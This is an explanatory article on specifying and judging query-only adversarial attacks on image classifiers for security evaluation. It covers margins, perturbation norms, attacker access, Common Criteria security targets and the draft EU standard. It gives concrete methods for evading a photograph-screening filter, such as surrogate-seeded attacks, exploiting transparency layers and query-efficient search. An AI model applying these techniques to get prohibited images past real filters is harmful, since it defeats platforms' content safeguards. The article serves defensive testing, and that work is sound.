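# Query-only attacks on image classifiers: specifying them in a security evaluation and judging their success

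## What a query-only attack on an image classifier is

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns the name of a class, such as "cat" or "stop sign". A query-only attack makes the program return a wrong name. The attacker sends it slightly altered pictures and uses its answers to choose the next alteration, without seeing the program's inner workings. Researchers usually call these attacks "black-box", but that term also covers attacks that need no answers from the classifier.

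In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) traces the wider family to work from 1988 and to attacks on spam filters in 2004. Interest in images dates from about 2013, when two groups independently found efficient ways to generate misleading inputs for neural networks.

Evaluators use the word "target" in two senses. The target model is the classifier under attack, together with any processing of the image or scores before the user receives an answer. The security target states what a system is claimed to withstand, and from which attacker. In the Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating the security of IT products, it is a formal document. For instance, the maker of a passport gate might claim that an attacker limited to a thousand submissions and barely visible changes cannot make the gate misidentify a face. That claim would belong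 in the security target, and a tester would check it by attacking the target model.

### Pixels, scores and the margin

A classifier takes an image as a list of numbers. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) write a greyscale image of h by w pixels as a vector x with hw entries, each giving one pixel's intensity from 0 to 1. A colour image has three entries per pixel, for red, green and blue. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is therefore a vector of 3,072 numbers, and one of 224 by 224 pixels is a vector of 150,528.

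The classifier computes one score for each class from this vector. The final layer of a neural network produces raw scores, called logits, and the softmax function converts them into numbers between 0 and 1 that add up to 1, which people treat as probabilities. The predicted label is the class with the highest score. Softmax keeps the scores in the same order, so the logits and the probabilities give the same label.

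The margin condenses all these scores into a single number. Write f_k(x) for the score of class k and y for the true class. Then

L(x) = f_y(x) − max f_k(x), with the maximum taken over every class k other than y.

Suppose a photograph of a cat scores 0.70 for cat, 0.20 for dog and 0.10 for fox. The margin is the score for the correct label minus the highest other score, which here is 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50. After some alteration the scores are 0.41, 0.45 and 0.14, so the margin is −0.04 and the predicted label is "dog". The margin is positive when the predicted label is correct and negative when it is wrong, and its size shows how far the image is from the point where the label flips. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) tries to reduce this margin.

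Published formulas that look alike can differ in whether the value turns negative when the label flips. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) defines the attacker's loss as the highest score minus the second highest, whichever classes these belong to. In the cat example, this loss goes from 0.50 to +0.04. It shrinks as the label comes close to flipping, so it can guide an attack up to that point. But it never turns negative, so a tester who waited for a negative value would never record a success. Margins in logits and in probabilities also differ in size, although their signs agree.

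### How much the attacker may change

An adversarial example is an altered image that stays within a stated perturbation limit and that the target model misclassifies. Without the limit, the attack would be trivial, because the attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. Andriushchenko and colleagues also require every pixel value to lie between 0 and 1, so that the result is a valid image.

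The limit, usually written ε, is nearly always a bound on an lp norm, which measures the length of the difference between two vectors. Three norms are common. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single entry. The l2 norm is Euclidean distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The l0 norm is the number of entries that changed, regardless of the size of each change. These norms can rank the same alterations very differently, as can be shown with a greyscale image of four pixels with values 0.20, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.90.

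| Alteration | New pixel values | l-infinity | l2 | l0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pixel up by 0.04 | 0.24, 0.54, 0.54, 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 4 |
| One pixel up by 0.03, another down by 0.04 | 0.23, 0.46, 0.50, 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 2 |
| One pixel up by 0.40 | 0.60, 0.50, 0.50, 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 1 |

A limit can be interpreted only if its norm and scale are given. An l-infinity limit of 0.05 permits the first two alterations but not the last, while an l0 limit of one pixel permits only the last. The same l-infinity limit also allows a larger l2 change in a larger image. A common benchmark limit is 8/255 in l-infinity, or eight steps on the usual 255-step brightness scale. An attacker who changes every entry of a 224 by 224 colour image by that amount makes an l2 change of about 12.2.

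On colour images, l0 can count either pixels or individual colour values. Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its three colour values changes. Counting each value separately would count the same pixel up to three times, so a limit of 30 would allow changes to all three values in ten pixels, or to one value in each of thirty pixels.

The literature gives two reasons for limiting an attack to small changes to the image, and they may lead to different limits. Javeri and colleagues bound the change so that the image keeps its true label. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of 164 black-box attacks, describe the bound as a way for the attacker to avoid suspicion, which an attacker has little need to do if no person inspects the images. Carlini and Wagner concede that no norm perfectly measures how similar two images look to people. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence*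 (2026), a draft European standard on the cybersecurity of AI systems, defines an adversarial example by a "small perturbation", but the definition gives no figure.

### What the attacker wants and what the attacker can see

An untargeted attack succeeds if the target model returns any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model returns a particular class that the attacker chose beforehand. Making a face recognition system fail to recognise a person is an untargeted attack; making it identify that person as the head of security is a targeted one, which is harder. In a targeted attack the chosen class must have the highest score, so a negative margin is not enough. Carlini and Wagner distinguish between choosing the target class at random, choosing the easiest class to reach and choosing the hardest, and results for one choice do not apply to another.

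A query is one image submitted to the target model plus the answer that comes back. If the answer contains scores, the attacker can run a score-based attack, using the margin to learn from each submission whether the last alteration helped. If it contains only the predicted label, the attacker is limited to label-only attacks and learns much less, because most submissions return the same label as before. The query budget caps the number of submissions. *GuidedRay* (2026) gives a compact example of a fully specified attacker. The target model returns only its top label, and the attacker has a preset target class, a perturbation limit ε, at most Q queries and at least one genuine image of the target class. A specification could easily leave out the genuine image.

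Access to the target model divides attacks into three kinds.

- A white-box attacker has the architecture and the weights. That makes it possible to compute the gradient, which gives, for every entry of the image at once, the direction and rate at which a tiny change would move the margin.
- A query-only attacker sees answers and nothing else. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) puts the consequence plainly: without the parameters the attacker cannot compute the gradient, and has to estimate it from the answers or search without it.
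- A transfer attacker may see nothing of the target model before the final submission. This attacker builds adversarial examples on a surrogate model, with full white-box access to that one, and hopes that they also work on the target model.

Real attackers can combine queries with a surrogate model or partial knowledge of the target. Suya and colleagues call an attack "hybrid" when it uses a surrogate model to find a good starting point and then refines the image with queries, or when it uses the target model's answers to improve the surrogate. NIST uses "gray-box" for attacks with partial knowledge, such as when the attacker knows the architecture but not the weights. These combinations are a reason to distrust the label "black-box" on its own in a test report, because two attackers it describes may have very different resources and knowledge of the target.

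All of these are accuracy attacks. They take place after training, leave the model unchanged and aim to produce a wrong label. In data poisoning, the attacker inserts or modifies training data, which corrupts the model. In model extraction, the attacker tries to obtain information about the model, such as its architecture or weights. In membership inference, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in the training data. An attacker can also use queries for model extraction or membership inference, so a stream of odd queries does not by itself show which attack is under way. CEN-CENELEC classes both as confidentiality attacks and uses the term "model evasion" for attacks that alter a system's correct behaviour on specific inputs.

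### Which label counts as wrong

The literature has been loose about what a model's answer must differ from to count as wrong. In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) sorted earlier work into three definitions. Under "prediction change", the attack succeeds if the model's answer on the altered image differs from its answer on the original. Under "corrupted instance", the answer must differ from the true label of the original, and under "error region", from the true label of the altered image. Diochnos and colleagues prefer the error-region definition because only that one guarantees a real mistake, and they show that the definitions can give significantly different results for a simple class of learning problems.

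*Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out that altered images usually have no true labels, so error-region success typically can't be measured in practice. Evaluators instead use the original image's true label, which comes with the test set. Suya and colleagues found that the attacks they surveyed implicitly follow this convention, along with that of attacking only images the model first classified correctly.

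When an evaluation uses only images that the model classifies correctly, success can be measured against either the true label or the model's first answer, because the two are the same. They differ for a photograph of a cat that the model already calls a dog. Measured against the true label, the attack has succeeded before the attacker changes a pixel. Carlini and Wagner note that for a classifier with 80% accuracy, an attack free to take the easiest wrong class needs no change on 20% of images. Measured against the first answer, a change that makes the model answer "cat" counts as a success, although it corrects an error. *Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) measures success against the model's first answer, but it starts from correctly classified images and so counts the same events as measuring against the true label would.

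A remaining assumption is that the altered image keeps its true label. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) makes this assumption explicit, while most evaluations leave it implicit. The assumption can fail. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) tested handwritten digits that had been altered within norm limits to try to change how people read them. In one set, people agreed that 14 digits had changed and that 74 had not. In another, they agreed on the original label for only 34 and reached no consensus on 18. These images were designed to break the assumption, and some of the limits in this line of work were very generous. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) shows examples at l-infinity limits of 0.3 and 0.4, roughly 10 and 13 times 8/255.

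Ordinary benchmark attacks also cause this problem, but less often. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) found that they made about 10% of the adversarial test images invalid on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures. Some images had become ambiguous, and others had acquired features of a bird, deer or dog. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that a lecture audience agreed with the attacker's target label on images altered by no more than 8/255. This is weak evidence, because the audience voted by a show of hands and chose from a limited set of classes. The note is more useful to testers as a warning about attacks that exceed the limit. Earlier attacks on that defence were reported to reduce accuracy to near zero, but they used changes much larger than the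 limit. In preliminary results on CIFAR-100, attacks held to the limit left accuracy above 20%.

Where the true label does change, the usual count can overstate or understate the attack's success. If the altered picture now looks like a dog to people and the model answers "dog", the tester records a successful attack even though the model was right. The tester can also record robustness when the model is wrong, because it returns the old label for a digit that people now read differently. *Fundamental Tradeoffs* found that models more robust to ordinary adversarial examples tended to agree with people less often on digits altered in this second way. The evidence comes mostly from very small images and is a weaker guide to large photographs. But when images are small or the limit on changes is wide, someone should look at the successful examples before counting them.

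### Why an outside tester can see success

A tester can run a query-only attack and check its success without access to the inside of the system. The tester starts with an image and its true label, submits the image once to confirm that the classifier labels it correctly, and then submits altered versions. The tester has both the original and the altered images, so can calculate the size of each change. If a version within the size limit gets a wrong label, the output shows the failure, and anyone with the same image can submit it again. Membership inference, by contrast, produces a guess about the training data that only someone with a record of those data can confirm.

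A tester can still see a wrong label when the scores are misleading. Javeri and colleagues and Fu and colleagues propose defences that distort the returned scores to mislead attackers but leave the top label unchanged, so that honest users get the same answers as before. The margin the tester computes may be the wrong size, but its sign still agrees with the label. A tester should judge success by the label that the complete target model returns, because that is what its users receive.

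A query-only attack requires the tester to receive the classifier's answers. Suya and colleagues describe attackers who have only one-way communication with the system, such as someone who writes a malicious file but cannot query the victim's filter. An outsider is in much the same position when an image classifier sends its output only to an alarm or an internal database, and the tester then needs the operator to supply the answers.

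## Writing the attacker and the claim into the security target

Suppose a website uses an outside service to screen photographs before publishing them. A user uploads a file, and the service returns one word, "flagged" or "permitted". The service's maker claims that an attacker can change at most 10% of correctly flagged images to "permitted", using up to 1,000 queries per image and an l-infinity limit of 4/255.

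The claim specifies the attacker's goal, the form of the answer, a query budget, a perturbation limit and a threshold. It does not specify which parts of the service are under test, what data and other models the attacker holds, or how much computing time is available. Some of the numbers can be read in more than one way. Two laboratories could therefore follow the claim faithfully and reach opposite verdicts.

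### The boundary of the tested system

The service decodes the uploaded file, shrinks the picture to the classifier's input size, and may also recompress it before passing it to the classifier. A tester can attack this whole chain or the classifier alone, and the two tests can give different results.

Suppose a user uploads a photograph 896 pixels square, and the service shrinks it to 224 by 224 by averaging each block of 4 by 4 pixels. If an attacker moves every pixel value up or down at random by four steps on the 255-step scale, the changes within each block largely cancel, and their average is typically about one step (4/√16). Against the bare classifier, the same attacker can change every input pixel by the full four steps. Moving all the pixels in a block in the same direction restores the full effect, but the attacker has to know or guess how the service shrinks pictures.

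The whole service can also be easier to attack than the classifier alone, because it can have faults that a test of the classifier would miss. For example, if the service ignores a file's transparency layer, an attacker can make a file that people see as a harmful picture but the classifier receives as a harmless one.

The boundary also affects the perturbation limit. Saving an altered picture as a JPEG changes its pixel values again, so a picture that was within four steps of the original may no longer be. The specification should therefore state which version of the picture the tester measures. For a claim about uploads, the natural choice is the uploaded file after decoding, at its original size.

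The security target should also specify whether rate limits apply during the test. If the service accepts 200 uploads per account per day, an attacker with one account needs five days to spend 1,000 queries, and an attacker with five accounts needs one day. The limit slows the attack without reducing the number of queries it needs. But a tester who must obey the limit while attacking 500 images may need up to 500,000 uploads, which would take almost seven years on one account. Cutting the test short would make the classifier look robust when only the rate limit had held the attacker back. The operator can switch the limit off for the test, or the maker can claim it as a separate protection, which the tester should then try to bypass.

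### What counts as a success

The screening service has only two answers, so any wrong answer on a flagged image is the one the attacker wants. A service that also gave reasons, such as "weapon" or "violence", would need a more careful definition of success, because an attack that changed "weapon" to "violence" would produce a wrong label but the website would still block the photograph. A tester who counts any wrong label as a success will usually report a higher success rate than one who counts only "permitted".

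The direction of the change also matters. Suppose a tester attacks 500 correctly flagged images and 500 correctly permitted ones, and changes the classifier's answer on 40 of the flagged images and 100 of the permitted ones. The success rate is 8% for changes from flagged to permitted, which is the direction the claim covers, and 14% over all 1,000 images. If the threshold is 10%, the classifier passes at the first rate and fails at the second, so the verdict is ambiguous unless the claim states the direction.

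The claim also needs to state the denominator of the attack success rate. Suppose the service correctly flags 500 of 600 prohibited photographs, and an attacker then changes 45 of those 500 to "permitted". The attack success rate is 45 out of 500, or 9%, and the claim holds. Yet 145 of the 600 photographs, or 24%, get past the service, because it had already missed 100. The claim covers only the errors the attack adds, so a buyer also needs the ordinary error rate.

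A success condition has to require the wrong answer and the small change in the same image. This is easy to overlook with label-only attacks, which, according to Suya and colleagues, usually start from a reference image that already gets the answer the attacker wants and then reduce its distance from the original. Against the screening service, the attacker would start with a permitted photograph. Nearly every image the attack keeps along the way would get "permitted", but most would be far outside the 4/255 limit. The tester should count a success only once the image is within the limit, and should submit that exact file.

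Every image within 4/255 of the original is also within 8/255, so the true success rate cannot be lower at 8/255 than at 4/255. A claim that holds at 8/255 therefore also holds at 4/255 for the same attacker, but not necessarily the reverse.

### What the attacker sees and holds

Suya and colleagues classify an attacker's access and resources along four axes. They developed this taxonomy because published attacks made such different assumptions that comparing their success rates could be misleading.

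| Axis | Settings, starting with the least helpful to the attacker |
|---|---|
| Interactive access | No queries before the final submission; queries allowed |
| Output detail | Label only; scores for the top k classes; scores for all classes |
| Quality of auxiliary data | No overlap with the target model's training data; partial overlap; complete overlap |
| Quantity of auxiliary data | Too little to train a useful model; enough to train one |

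Auxiliary data are the images the attacker holds at the start. Their quality depends on whether they come from the same distribution as the training data, in both images and labels. "Complete overlap" therefore covers new images from the same source as well as the training set itself. No fixed threshold separates too little data from enough. Suya and colleagues suggest setting one by how close the accuracy of a surrogate trained on the data comes to that of the target model. They treat ready-made models separately, because an attacker with no data can download a classifier that someone else trained on very similar images.

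The amount of detail in a classifier's output can have a very large effect on an attack's success. Suya and colleagues report that, with a limit of 10,000 queries, the best label-only attack had a 20% success rate, while attacks that see every score had near-perfect success. A claim that does not state what each query returns covers both kinds of attack.

The middle setting is common because commercial services often return scores for only the few most likely classes, but researchers have studied it least. The survey found only one attack designed for it. Suya and colleagues built a second by adapting Square Attack, and tested both in targeted attacks where the attacker saw the top label and its score. The new attack clearly beat the old one, but a label-only attack, which ignored the score, did better than both for most of the range. Since an attacker can always ignore the scores, a tester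 whose target returns a few of them should also run label-only attacks. Otherwise the result may show only that the chosen attack used the score poorly.

Surrogate models can reduce the number of queries just as sharply. In an experiment where the attacker could see all scores, Square Attack succeeded on every image and needed 2,317 queries on average. Suya and colleagues then gave the attacker four surrogates. The attacker built adversarial examples on the surrogates, tried them on the target model, and ran Square Attack only on the images where they failed. Success stayed at 100%, and the average fell to 117 queries. An earlier method that used the same surrogates in a more elaborate way needed 1,242 queries and succeeded on 97.7% of images. Its inventors had compared it with Square Attack running without surrogates, which made it look stronger than it was.

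If the average is 117 queries, at most 11.7% of the images can have needed 1,000 or more, because a larger share would push the average above 117. The attacker with surrogates would therefore succeed on at least 88% of images within a cap of 1,000 queries. An average of 2,317 does not guarantee any minimum success rate within that cap. These figures come from a score-based attack and do not predict results for the screening service, but they show why the specification should treat "no surrogate models" and "any public model" as different claims.

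The four axes produce 24 combinations, and the survey, which covers work up to 2023, found no published attack for 12 of them. One of these 12, in which the attacker sees only labels but has plenty of data that partly resemble the training set, fits the screening service well. Suya and colleagues consider such data the most realistic case, since anyone can collect similar pictures from the internet but few can sample from a company's private collection. A tester must then adapt an attack made for a different setting. A low success rate may partly reflect the lack of good attacks, so the report should name the attack and describe the adaptation.

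### What the attacker can spend

A query budget needs to specify whether it caps the queries for each image or the average across images. "1,000 queries each" could mean either. With 500 images, both readings allow 500,000 queries in total, but an average lets the attacker use fewer queries on easy images and 5,000 on a hard one.

The security target also needs a rule for queries used in preparation. An attacker can use the target model's answers to train a surrogate once, then use that surrogate against every later image. Suya and colleagues cite a method of this kind that takes at least 4 million queries for models trained on CIFAR-10. That is far beyond the query budget for any one image, but 4 million queries spread over 10,000 images is only 400 per image. If the security target caps queries per image but has no rule on preparation, the tester has to decide whether the claim covers this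 attacker.

The query limit in the claim should come from how people use the system. Rate limits, fees and the risk of suspicion all restrict an attacker who goes through an online service. None of them applies when the model runs on the attacker's own device inside a secure enclave, a protected area of the processor that hides the weights but still answers queries. A claim limited to 1,000 queries would mean little in that setting, which Suya and colleagues give as their clearest example of unlimited access.

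Computing time matters most to an attacker who has surrogates. Suya and colleagues ran targeted transfer attacks for longer than the usual 40 rounds of adjustment, and one attack's success rate rose from under 20% to nearly 80%. It still took less time than a competing attack run for 40 rounds. They recommend comparing attacks at equal running time. But more time does not always help. Against a model trained to resist adversarial examples, one attack peaked after about ten rounds, while its progress measure on the surrogate kept improving. A specification should therefore set the maximum time and let the attacker stop earlier.

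### How a Common Criteria security target is built

In a Common Criteria evaluation, the security target defines what the laboratory will examine, and buyers can later read it to see what was examined. Common Criteria (2022) presents the security target's contents as a chain of reasoning.

The security target first describes the target of evaluation, the product or part of a product under examination. It then defines the security problem through threats, the organisation's own security policies and assumptions. Security objectives divide the solution between the product and its operational environment, which is everything outside the product's boundary. Functional requirements restate the product's objectives in standard language, and assurance requirements set out how the laboratory will check that the product meets them. A closing summary explains how the product meets the functional requirements.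 Each objective must trace back to part of the security problem, and each functional requirement must trace back to an objective.

The fields of a query-only attack fit into this structure as follows.

| Field | Place in the security target |
|---|---|
| Boundary, version and settings | Description of the target of evaluation |
| Attacker's goal | Threat, as the harmful action |
| Data, surrogate models, time and computation | Threat, as the attacker's resources |
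| Query budget | Threat, as the attacker's opportunity; also a functional requirement if the product enforces a cap |
| What each query returns | Description of the product, and a functional requirement |
| Perturbation limit, success condition and threshold | Functional requirement |
| Choice and depth of attacks | Assurance requirements |

Assumptions are the riskiest place to put any of these fields, because evaluators accept them as true without testing them. If the maker of the screening service writes "attackers submit no more than 1,000 versions of a photograph" as an assumption, the laboratory will not check whether anything enforces that limit, as it would have to if the limit were written as a function of the product. Common Criteria permits assumptions only about the operational environment, not about how the product behaves. The maker may therefore assume that "the hosting company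 keeps the model file secret", but not that "the classifier ignores small changes".

The boundary can hide a claim in the same way. When a supplier will not provide the evidence needed to evaluate a component, the security target has to treat the component as part of the environment and add the objective that it works as intended. A screening service that rents its classifier from another company could end up with the classifier outside the boundary. The laboratory would then evaluate the upload page and assume that the classifier resists attack. Persson (2024), in *Introduction to Common Criteria for developers, evaluators and certifiers*, advises choosing a boundary that contains the security functions and that the laboratory can evaluate, but these two aims may conflict when the classifier is rented.

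A maker normally takes functional requirements from the Common Criteria catalogue. If nothing there is suitable, the maker has to define an "extended component", a new template for a requirement. The template must be clear and unambiguous, and an evaluator must be able to check systematically whether a product meets it. Templates can contain blanks, all of which the maker must fill in when writing a security target. For example, one catalogue entry requires a product to detect when a certain number of failed logins has occurred, and leaves the number blank. An extended component for adversarial images could have blanks for the query budget, norm, limit and threshold, so that the maker would have to specify all four.

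A threshold above zero is compatible with Common Criteria, because a product can counter a threat by sufficiently reducing it without removing it. But the assurance requirements have to match the threat. For example, Common Criteria considers a security target inconsistent if it describes a very capable attacker but asks for little or no vulnerability analysis. The depth of that analysis depends on attack potential, the scheme's measure of an attacker's effort.

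The security target must also name the edition of the general model it follows. ISO (2026) has published a newer edition. The final draft of that edition kept the sections on the security problem and threats.

### Whether a published model exists

No published security target or protection profile (a reusable set of requirements for a type of product) appears to cover adversarial images, so an author currently has to write the extended component from scratch.

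Work to fill the gap is at an early stage. ISO has approved a project, ISO/IEC AWI 26160, to extend the Common Criteria standards to AI functions, and a working group has prepared a draft. The draft includes notes on applying the existing assurance requirements to AI and discusses a possible new class of functional requirements for AI. The work began on 3 February 2026, according to *ISO/IEC AWI 26160*, a project page of DIN, the German standards institute.

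The programme of the International Common Criteria Conference (ICCC) in Rome included a talk on 1 October 2026 about protection profiles for AI systems. ICCC's *Agnostic AI Protection Profile in the Era of the EU AI Act* (2026) describes the presenters' work as a proposal, so it is not evidence that a profile has been certified. Another conference notice, *Panel Discussion*, states that current evaluation methods "might not fully capture the security posture of AI systems".

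### Article 15(5) and the draft European standard

Article 15(5) of the EU's AI Act sets a cybersecurity requirement for high-risk AI systems, and CEN-CENELEC wrote the draft standard prEN 18282 to support it. The draft's stated aim is an appropriate level of resilience against unauthorised third parties who try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. Its scope includes measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks such as "adversarial examples or model evasion".

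CEN-CENELEC sent the draft to its members for comment in May 2026, with a warning on the cover that the text is not a European Standard and may change. A security target can cite it as a draft but cannot claim conformity with a finished standard. The high-risk duties now start later than the EU first planned, on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026). In the meantime, the *Cybersecurity guideline* from AESIA, Spain's AI supervision agency, offers recommendations that are not legally binding.

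Under the draft's definition, an adversarial example must cause "significantly different and unwanted behaviour" of the AI system. Because the definition refers to the system, it favours testing the whole service over the classifier alone. It also suggests that a change from "weapon" to "violence" might not qualify if the website blocks the photograph either way. The draft's definition of model evasion refers to *correct* behaviour, which fits measuring the success rate on images that were correctly flagged before the attack. Neither definition mentions a query budget.

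The draft's section on adversarial testing includes the heading "Attacker knowledge assumptions", as does the CEN-CENELEC edition published in Germany. This heading could mislead someone who is also writing a Common Criteria security target. In a security target, the attacker's knowledge belongs in the description of the threat, because evaluators would accept it without testing if it were listed under "Assumptions".

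The draft applies to high-risk systems, but providers of other systems can use it too. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, a provider can use another measure instead, as long as the technical documentation justifies the choice. For example, a provider that relies on a query cap because retraining the classifier is impractical would have to explain that in the documentation.

### The photograph-screening claim in full

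The maker of the screening service could complete the original claim like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Boundary | Version 3.2 of the service: file decoding, shrinking, classifier and decision rule. Rate limits are outside the boundary and off during the test |
| Goal | Change the answer on a prohibited photograph from "flagged" to "permitted" |
| Answer to each query | One word, with no score or reason |
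| Query budget | At most 1,000 altered versions of each photograph, across all attacks together. Unused queries do not carry over, and there are no preparation queries |
| Perturbation limit | No colour value changes by more than 4 steps out of 255, measured on the decoded upload at its original size |
| Data | Up to 100,000 public photographs, none from the maker's own collection |
| Surrogate models | Any publicly released image classifier, and any model trained on the data above |
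| Time and computation | One hour on one graphics processor for each photograph |
| Success condition | The service answers "permitted" to a file within the limit, and does so again when the tester resubmits it as a check outside the budget |
| Threshold | At most 10% of the prohibited photographs that the service flags before any alteration |

The threat would then be a user who wants to publish a prohibited photograph and submits altered versions until the classifier labels one "permitted". This user has public data and public models but no access to the service's own model. The secrecy of the model file depends on the hosting company, so it becomes an objective for the environment. The maker's objective for the product is to keep such a user from succeeding with more than a small share of photographs.

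The functional requirement states that objective precisely. Its template would leave the italicised parts blank: "The service shall answer *flagged* to every altered version submitted, for at least *90%* of correctly flagged photographs, when an attacker submits at most *1,000* versions of each and changes no colour value by more than *4* steps out of 255." The assurance requirements would set the depth of the attack testing. The maker would decide separately whether to add white-box tests.

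Suppose a laboratory now tests the service with 600 prohibited photographs, and the service correctly flags 500 of them. The laboratory runs two label-only attacks, A and B, allowing each 1,000 queries per photograph. Attack A succeeds on 38 photographs and attack B on 31. Both succeed on 14 of these, so at least one attack succeeds on 55. The laboratory then repeats the test, allowing each attack 500 queries per photograph, and at least one succeeds on 52.

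| Way of counting | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attack A alone, 1,000 queries | 38 of 500 | 7.6% |
| Either attack, 1,000 queries each | 55 of 500 | 11.0% |
| Either attack, 1,000 queries each, divided by all prohibited photographs | 55 of 600 | 9.2% |
| Either attack, 500 queries each | 52 of 500 | 10.4% |

Under the original wording, the maker could point to 7.6% and a critic to 11.0%. The completed specification rules out the 11.0% because running both attacks in full takes up to 2,000 queries per photograph. It rules out the 9.2% because the denominator includes photographs that the service never flagged. Attack A alone stays within the budget and below the threshold. An attacker who splits the 1,000 queries between the two attacks also stays within the budget but succeeds on 10.4% of the 500 photographs, two more than the threshold. However, the claim concerns all correctly flagged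 photographs, and a different sample of 500 could easily have given 48 successes or 56. The specification therefore also has to state how much the laboratory allows for chance.

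## What a query-only test requires compared with a white-box test

The laboratory in the last example judged the screening service by its one-word answers. It could have run a white-box test if the maker had also provided the classifier's weights and code. The two tests require different things from the maker and the tester, and their results support different conclusions.

### What the tester needs

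| Requirement | White-box test | Query-only test |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and code | Both, for the exact version under test | Neither |
| Differentiable path | From the output back to every pixel, with a stand-in for any step that has no useful gradient | None |
| Output detail | Everything the model computes | Only what the claim lets each query return |
| Model calls per image | Often tens to thousands of steps | From one query to tens of thousands |
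| Computation | A forward and a backward pass for each step | A forward pass for each query, on the operator's machines if the service is live |
| Permission and confidentiality | An agreement that protects the maker's trade secrets | The operator's consent to many odd submissions |

A path through a system is differentiable if the tester can calculate how a tiny change to the input affects the output. A neural network's path from pixels to scores is normally differentiable, because training uses the same calculation. The screening service adds steps that are not differentiable. Recompression rounds numbers and the decision rule turns a score into a word, so a tiny change to the upload usually doesn't change the result of these steps. A white-box tester has to use the score instead of the word and find a substitute for the rounding. A query-only tester needs neither workaround, because the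 file goes through the whole service, including these steps.

A query-only test needs less access than a white-box test but can need more computation. As a rule of thumb, a backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass. A white-box attack of 100 steps, each with one forward and one backward pass, therefore needs the equivalent of 300 forward passes per photograph, or 150,000 for 500 photographs. A query-only attack that uses all of its 1,000 queries on each photograph needs 500,000 forward passes.

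### The cost of a missing gradient

The gradient has one entry for each value in the image, and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. A white-box attacker obtains all the entries with one forward pass and one backward pass. A query-only attacker who sees scores can estimate them one at a time, by raising a single value by a small amount h and measuring how the margin L responds:

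g_i ≈ (L(x + h·e_i) − L(x)) / h

Here e_i is 1 at entry i and 0 everywhere else. The starting margin L(x) is the same for every entry, so the attacker queries it only once. Each entry then requires one more query, which makes 150,529 queries for one gradient. At the screening service's limit of 200 uploads a day, one account would need just over two years to estimate one gradient, even if the service returned scores. An attack that followed the gradient for 100 steps would need about 15 million queries for a single image.

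Practical attacks need far fewer queries. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested Square Attack, which uses the classifier's output scores, on ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. With an l-infinity limit of 0.05, the attack needed an average of 73 queries to fool the classifier, and a median of 11.

An attacker can save queries because it doesn't need the whole gradient. Any change that lowers the margin is useful, even if another would lower it faster. For very small changes, reversing a pattern reverses its effect on the margin, so about half of all random patterns help. The attacker can test each pattern with one query and keep it if the margin falls.

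The attacker can also reduce the number of unknowns. If all the pixels in each 8 by 8 block move together, with one value per colour, the number falls from 150,528 to 2,352. Under an l-infinity limit, successful attacks usually push nearly every value as far as the limit allows, so the attacker only has to choose whether to raise or lower each one. Some patterns are effective even before the attacker has learned anything about the image. Andriushchenko and colleagues found that many common image networks are especially sensitive to vertical stripes, and against one of them, the median attack succeeded on its first query.

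These savings shrink when the attacker sees only labels. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) reports that a targeted label-only attack usually takes 10,000 to 50,000 queries. A surrogate model can restore some of the savings. In an experiment on ResNet-50 with an l-infinity limit of 16/255, starting a label-only attack from a change computed on a surrogate reduced the average from 10,522 queries to 2,350. Half of the images needed at most 12 queries, so the other half must have averaged more than 4,600.

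### From no queries to full knowledge

Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, treat the query-only and white-box settings as two ends of one scale, measured in queries. As the number of queries grows without limit, the attacker learns the model's answer to every possible image and can find adversarial examples as well as someone who has the weights. They ask how many queries an attacker needs to gain a large part of that ability.

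Their definition of query complexity measures an attacker against the best possible attack. If changes within the limit could make a model wrong on 60% of images, an attacker with few queries has to make it wrong on at least half that share, or 30%. The query complexity is the smallest number of queries with which some attacker can reach half of the best possible error rate for at least 99% of the training sets the model might have learned from.

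In this definition, Głuch and Urbanke allow the attacker unlimited computation and assume that the attacker knows the data distribution, the true labels and the training method. The attacker doesn't know which examples the model was trained on, and so cannot reconstruct the model. But the attacker can still train surrogates on similar data, and if the resulting adversarial examples transfer well enough, the query complexity is zero.

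The attacker must also make every query before committing to a rule for altering all images. The number of queries is therefore a total for all images, unlike the screening claim's budget of 1,000 queries per photograph.

The main theorem gives a minimum number of queries, and a counting argument shows where it comes from. Each query returns one of two labels, so q queries can produce at most 2^q different sequences of answers, and the attacker can end up with at most 2^q different rules. Let s be the largest share of the possible trained models that any single rule defeats. All the rules together then defeat at most a share 2^q × s. If the attacker must succeed with probability 1 − κ, it follows that

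q ≥ log₂((1 − κ)/s).

If no single rule defeats more than one model in a million and the attacker must succeed 99% of the time, the attacker needs at least 20 queries. This minimum is high when the class boundary moves a lot from one training sample to the next, which Głuch and Urbanke call high entropy.

The paper applies the theorem to two artificial tasks. In the first, the data lie on two parallel lines, and the model gives each point the label of its nearest training example. The number of queries needed grows at least in proportion to the size of the training set, because each stretch of the boundary depends only on nearby examples. If the model instead learned a single straight boundary, an attacker could find two points on it by binary search, and a larger training set would not increase the number of queries.

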